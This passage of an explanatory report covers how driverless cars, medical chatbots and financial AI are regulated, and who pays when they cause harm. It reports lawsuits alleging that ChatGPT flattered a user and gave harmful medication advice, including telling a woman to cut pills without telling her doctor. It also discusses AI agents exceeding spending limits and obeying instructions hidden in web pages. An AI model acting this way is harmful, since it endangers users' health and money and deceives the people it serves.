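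The government sides with the second group. It argues that nobody has defined a measurable standard above "careful and competent", and that a stricter British rule would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation. Suppose the proposed standard would prevent 50 injuries a year starting now, while a tougher one would prevent 60 a year but delay the cars by a year. After three years, the proposed standard would have prevented 150 injuries and the tougher one 120. The tougher one would catch up after six years, but it might never do so if the cars would improve anyway once on the road. The argument assumes that cars passing the test are safer than the drivers they replace, and the only operating evidence the government describes in detail comes from Waymo in America.

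The government proposes to judge whether vehicles meet the standard by testing their behaviour. The tests would cover vehicle control, noticing and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to conditions. This makes sense before launch, when a fleet has driven too few miles for its crash rate to be very informative. Behaviour tests can also catch faults that crash rates miss, such as Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses.

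A behavioural test can still miss rare situations that nobody thought to include, so the Act also requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's performance every year. The draft principles don't cover what happens when a car hands control back to a person, which the government plans to cover in other rules.

### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act will set extra requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amending law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cooley (2026).

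The new dates depend on the type of system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. According to National Law Review, the first group includes credit assessment and the second includes medical devices.

| Use | Does the Act treat it as high-risk? | Main duties apply from |
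|---|---|---|
| Assessing a consumer's creditworthiness | Yes | December 2027 |
| Setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes | December 2027 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes, if the provider intends that use | December 2027, or August 2028 for some medical devices |
| Medical software that needs a notified body | Yes | August 2028 |
| Recommending investments or a budget | Not listed | No date |
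| Driving a car | Left mostly to vehicle-approval law | No direct date |
| General-purpose chatbot | Usually not, without a high-risk intended purpose | Lighter duties already apply |

In finance, the high-risk list covers AI that assesses consumers but not AI that advises them. Software that a bank uses to decide whether to refuse a loan will need human oversight, but a chatbot that persuades someone to take out a loan probably won't. The chatbot's maker must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and companies that build general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting those models. Neither requirement limits the error rate for health or financial advice.

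### What stricter entry rules would cost

Consumers can't easily check advice, and many mistakes take years to appear, so there is a good case for making companies test their products before release. TISA, a British financial industry body, warns that people may act on unsuitable AI recommendations with no one clearly accountable (*mallowstreet's FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools*). It wants chatbots to explain their limits and direct people to regulated firms. TISA represents companies that compete with chatbots, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

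Strict rules could also take help away from people who have no other source. In the West Health survey, 14% of recent users had turned to AI partly because they couldn't pay for a doctor, and 14% had skipped a visit because of what AI told them, though the two groups may overlap. If they didn't overlap and nothing else mattered, blocking the chatbots would do good only if the average harm from a skipped visit exceeded the average benefit of a chatbot's advice to someone who couldn't afford a doctor. Nobody has measured either the harm or the benefit.

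Approval also takes time, and AI models change quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. If a regulator had to approve each one before it could answer a health question, people might spend months using an older model that made more mistakes. The FDA already lets some device makers agree on planned updates with it in advance, which could reduce the delay, but the maker of a general-purpose model can't fully list beforehand how it will change.

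These costs are a reason not to license every chatbot that discusses illness or money, but a much weaker reason not to test particular features. A company that connects a chatbot to medical records or lets it trade has chosen to offer a more consequential service. Regulators could reasonably require it to show, before launch, how often that service misses emergencies or exceeds its permissions. For ordinary chats, they could make companies publish results from a standard set of realistic conversations, but let them release the chatbot without prior approval. Britain's government already has the power to regulate specific financial activities without requiring full authorisation, and Mills suggests using it if evidence of harm grows.

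Mills also recommends a free, public-interest AI service for financial guidance, which people could use if commercial chatbots became more restricted. A&O Shearman doubts that the case for funding it is strong enough. The service would need the same testing as a commercial product, since the charity that tried the government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, doubted its accuracy too.

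## When someone is harmed, who finds out and who pays?

American regulators usually learn of a serious driverless-taxi crash within days, but no general American rule requires a chatbot company to report that its advice put a user in hospital. Injured people can sue in either case. A Florida jury has awarded damages against Tesla over a driver-assistance crash, and a Canadian tribunal has ordered an airline to pay for its chatbot's mistake. No court appears to have decided whether the maker of a general-purpose chatbot must pay for bad medical or financial advice.

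### How regulators learn about crashes

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named carmakers, software companies and taxi operators to report certain crashes on American public roads. It covers crashes in which the vehicle's driving automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact. The reporting deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash.

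| What happened | Automated driving (levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
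| Less damage, but the car hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | No report |

Companies can't wait to confirm a crash before reporting it, because even an unverified news story or lawsuit triggers the reporting deadline. Companies that report late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the 106 companies now on the agency's list will report about 3,700 driver-assistance crashes and 5,400 automated-driving crashes a year. These totals don't show which technology is safer, because only the automated-driving total includes crashes with minor damage and neither total accounts for miles driven. NHTSA declined to add mileage, saying that its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning and was not designed to compare technologies.

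The order covers only physical impacts, so Waymo did not have to report its illegal passes of school buses in Austin; the school district counted those. Companies also can't report crashes they don't know about. A taxi operator is unlikely to miss a crash because it owns its cars, but a company whose software runs in other people's cars is more likely to. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, NHTSA began investigating one such company, comma.ai, in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11.

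The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

### Why harmful answers are harder to find

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally have 30 days to tell the FDA that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have reporting duties too. These duties apply only to devices. Most chatbots don't count as devices under the intended-use test, so they can reach the public without review and their makers don't have to report injuries.

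Financial regulators rely more on complaints. Authorised British firms normally have eight weeks to answer a complaint, and they report their complaint numbers to the FCA. Complaints reveal only the mistakes that customers notice.

California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but the term covers events such as losing control of a model or a catastrophe that kills many people. A wrong drug dose for one patient wouldn't normally count. The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the European Commission.

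Even the European duty depends on someone connecting the injury to the chatbot. If a man with a blood clot stays at home because a chatbot told him to rest, his hospital will record the clot, but neither the doctors nor the company will know about the conversation unless he or his family mentions it. Most of the known cases have therefore come from lawsuits and journalists.

### The medical lawsuits against OpenAI

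Four lawsuits from 2026 concern medical or drug advice. The table contains only allegations, and no court has ruled on any of them. The details come from ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* and *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

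| Person harmed | Suit | Alleged advice | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Nelson, 19 | 12 May | Take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement | Fatal overdose |
| Scott Winters, 55 | 22 July | Rest at home instead of seeking care | Near-fatal clot in the lungs |
| David Rosenthal, 39 | By mid-October | Which medications to take for his mental health, and how much | Time in hospital |
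| Bowen Wan, 31 | 27 October | A schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication | Fatal seizure |

Winters, a Florida pastor, exchanged hundreds of messages with GPT-4o in 2025 about dizziness and changes in his blood pressure. According to Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, his complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him he would need eight to ten episodes of dizziness before the problem became urgent. It also alleges that ChatGPT praised his "recliner-based micro-recovery" and advised him to see a doctor in only one early conversation.

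The complaint suggests two ways this advice could have harmed Winters. He says he had symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else, so the advice delayed his treatment. One of his doctors allegedly said that lying still in the recliner had caused the embolism, in which case the advice helped cause it. Both could be true, but a court would need to know roughly when the clots formed.

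The suit also cites the small Mount Sinai test's finding that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies. That finding is weak evidence for this case because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after Winters fell ill.

OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals. It also says GPT-4o had safeguards to identify people who might be in a serious medical crisis and encourage them to get help. If the complaint quotes the messages accurately and fairly, those safeguards failed in Winters's case. He would still have to prove that the failure was legally OpenAI's fault and that it caused his injury.

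*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025. She asked it whether they could cut up her pills, apparently an antidepressant, without telling the doctor, and ChatGPT reportedly replied "yes, you can absolutely do that". A written schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication would be stronger evidence against OpenAI than this general encouragement. OpenAI could argue that she had already been having seizures almost daily for years, and that one might have killed her at any dose.

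### Can software practise medicine without a licence?

The suits over Nelson, Winters and Wan allege that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. States require licences to stop unqualified people from treating patients, and a personal dosing schedule looks much more like treatment than an encyclopedia article does. But lawmakers wrote those rules for people, and judges have not yet decided whether a company can break them through a chatbot's answers.

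Nelson's parents also rely on California's ban on AI whose advice appears to come from a licensed clinician, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The ban took effect in January 2026, seven months after the advice that allegedly killed their son. The timing is less of a problem for Wan's parents, because she died in 2026.

Even a successful licensing claim might not bring much money. California's unfair competition law, which Nelson's parents and Winters both use, lets courts order refunds and changes to a business but not damages for an injury. Nelson's parents have asked for an order making OpenAI pause its healthcare products. Injured people depend mainly on negligence or product defect claims for compensation.

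### Is an answer a product, a service or speech?

If courts treat ChatGPT as a product, an injured user may only have to show that a defect in it caused the harm, but if they treat it as a service, the user generally has to prove that OpenAI was careless. A San Francisco court is coordinating a group of cases against OpenAI, many of them over suicide or self-harm. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings there, according to National Law Review. The court's decision on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service could also shape the medical suits.

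Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend it to features of social media platforms. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it distinguished the book from navigation charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as technical tools. A chatbot has something in common with both, since it produces prose like that in a book but also calculates a result for one user's situation.

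Companies may also argue that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech. In *Garcia*, a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead in 2025. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers bring such cases, says the ruling established that chatbot output is not protected speech. National Law Review says only that the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output is protected. National Law Review's account is safer because the judge ruled at an early stage and the parties later agreed to settle.

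Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. It seems a poor fit for chatbots, which write their own answers, and according to National Law Review the defence is highly unlikely to succeed. Claimants may also not need to show that a chatbot is legally a product if they can show negligence. In March 2026 a Californian jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user.

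### Terms of use and proof of cause

When Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented about him, the company argued that its terms of use warn users about errors, particularly in "high-stakes contexts" (Ballard Spahr, 2024). A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 and found no negligence (ABA Journal). That ruling is a weak guide to the medical suits. OpenAI argued that the person who saw the accusation against Walters knew it was false, whereas Winters says he believed ChatGPT and acted on its advice.

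Terms can also limit how much a company pays or require disputes to go to private arbitration. These terms protect companies less well when someone is hurt. British law, for example, doesn't let a business use its terms to avoid liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

Companies can also argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. OpenAI takes this position in a lawsuit over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is harder to make about medical advice, because OpenAI knows that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health and has built a feature for them.

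Causation may be the hardest part to prove. A claimant has to show what would have happened without the bad advice, which is difficult even in experiments. Chat logs help by recording what the chatbot wrote and sometimes how the user reacted, but they can't show whether a patient with a blood clot would otherwise have called a doctor, or whether the doctor would have found it.

Suppose a patient had a 40% chance of surviving if he went to hospital at once, but only a 10% chance by the time he went. The delay reduced his chance of survival by three-quarters. Yet his family can't show that he would probably have lived with prompt care, so Californian courts would generally reject their claim for his death. Some other states compensate families for a lost chance of survival.

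State governments can avoid some of these obstacles because they can often sue over a company's practices without proving how each person was harmed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, with many of the states' claims resembling earlier ones against Meta. Such cases can lead to penalties or product changes without fully compensating the people harmed.

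### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee bent down to look for his dropped phone while driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

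In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and not to compensate anyone:

Tesla's total = 0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The driver's larger share of the blame reduced the compensation Tesla owed for the victims' losses by two-thirds, but did not reduce the punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. The verdict shows that a company can share the blame for a crash even if it tells drivers they remain responsible.

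Tesla may still win the case on appeal, as the Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punitive damages. U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby, warned that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

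### Britain's plan to move responsibility from driver to company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving vehicle will have a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally can't be guilty of an offence such as speeding or dangerous driving while the self-driving feature is on. Regulators can instead fine the company, order it to put things right or suspend its authorisation.

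The person still has some duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. They must also stay fit to drive and take over when the car gives enough warning. Someone who sleeps through the warning can become responsible again.

Under a 2018 Act, if a car injures someone while driving itself, the car's insurer pays them, even if they were in the driving seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can refuse to cover an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a critical safety update.

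None of this helps drivers yet, and it won't cover driver assistance. A British driver who looks for a dropped phone while using a system like Autopilot will still be responsible.

### The airline that had to pay for its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the request because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

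In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had been negligent. Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, reasonable care, but its chatbot gave a wrong answer, and Moffatt reasonably relied on that answer and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

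The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt had unusually good evidence, including a screenshot of the answer and a clear price difference. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a company's own chatbot answering questions about the company's fares. If Moffatt had got the same wrong answer from ChatGPT, Air Canada could have replied that it hadn't given the answer, and OpenAI could have pointed to its terms of use.

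### Who pays when an AI agent spends the money?

Bank customers usually get their money back after an unauthorised payment but often don't after an authorised one. If a woman lets an AI agent spend up to $300 on a hotel and it pays $3,000 for the wrong week, she has authorised the agent but not that payment.

Under American rules for electronic payments from bank accounts, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without her actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. But if she gives someone access to her account and that person exceeds the agreed limit, she bears the loss until she tells the bank to stop that person's payments. Regulators wrote this rule with relatives and co-workers in mind. If an AI agent exceeded its limit, the bank would compare it to a relative with her card, and she could reply that software isn't a person.

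Under British rules, a bank normally has to refund a payment by the end of the next business day if the customer didn't consent to it in the way agreed with the bank. The woman's consent to a $300 limit helps her only if the bank's records include that limit. The standard record of an agent's permissions that Mills recommends would make the limit much easier to prove.

The table shows who is likely to bear the loss from a bank account. Nobody appears to have tested the two disputed cases in a higher court.

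| What went wrong | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over the agent and pays himself | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly | Mostly the bank |
| The agent exceeds its spending limit | Disputed, but the rule on shared access favours the bank | Disputed, and depends on what the customer consented to |
| The customer approves a payment to a fraudster the agent found | Usually the customer | Usually the banks, up to £85,000 for most domestic transfers |
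| The agent buys the wrong thing within its limits | The customer, unless the seller gives a refund | The customer, unless the seller gives a refund |

The British fraud rule, in force since October 2024, covers people whom criminals trick into sending money. It is less clear whether the rule covers payments made by an AI agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page, because the criminal has manipulated the software rather than the customer, who may never have seen the payment. The agent's maker could promise to refund such losses, which would also give it a strong reason to prevent them.

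### The same bad advice, with and without compensation

A 58-year-old British woman moves her £80,000 pension into a risky fund and ends up £20,000 worse off than she would have been in a suitable one. If an authorised adviser recommended the fund, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and it can order the firm to compensate her. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000. She still has to show that the advice was unsuitable, because neither body covers ordinary market losses.

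If a general-purpose chatbot recommended the same fund, she can use neither. She could sue, but the legal costs might exceed the £20,000. Many of the young investors who wrongly told the FCA that AI-generated financial information is regulated may discover their mistake only after they lose money.

Using a licensed adviser gives customers less protection in the United States. They can usually take a dispute with a broker to arbitration, but the national investor protection scheme covers assets that go missing when a brokerage fails, not losses from bad advice.

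### Laws that would change who pays

The largest change is a new EU directive on defective products, which expressly includes software and AI and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It would help someone in Winters's position because a court can presume a defect or its effects if the technology makes them too hard to prove, and the company then has to show otherwise.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help the woman with the pension. It also does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a printed health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. Chatbot companies will probably compare their answers to that article, while claimants will argue that the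 defective product is the software that produced the answer. The EU had also proposed a separate AI liability law, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Changes to American law are smaller or uncertain. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped companies that develop or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, a defence much like Air Canada's. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators proposed in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, but Congress has not passed it.

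A Florida bill would have moved in the opposite direction by limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowing punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can propose it again and that the state's attorney general has made overlapping arguments in the Tesla appeal.
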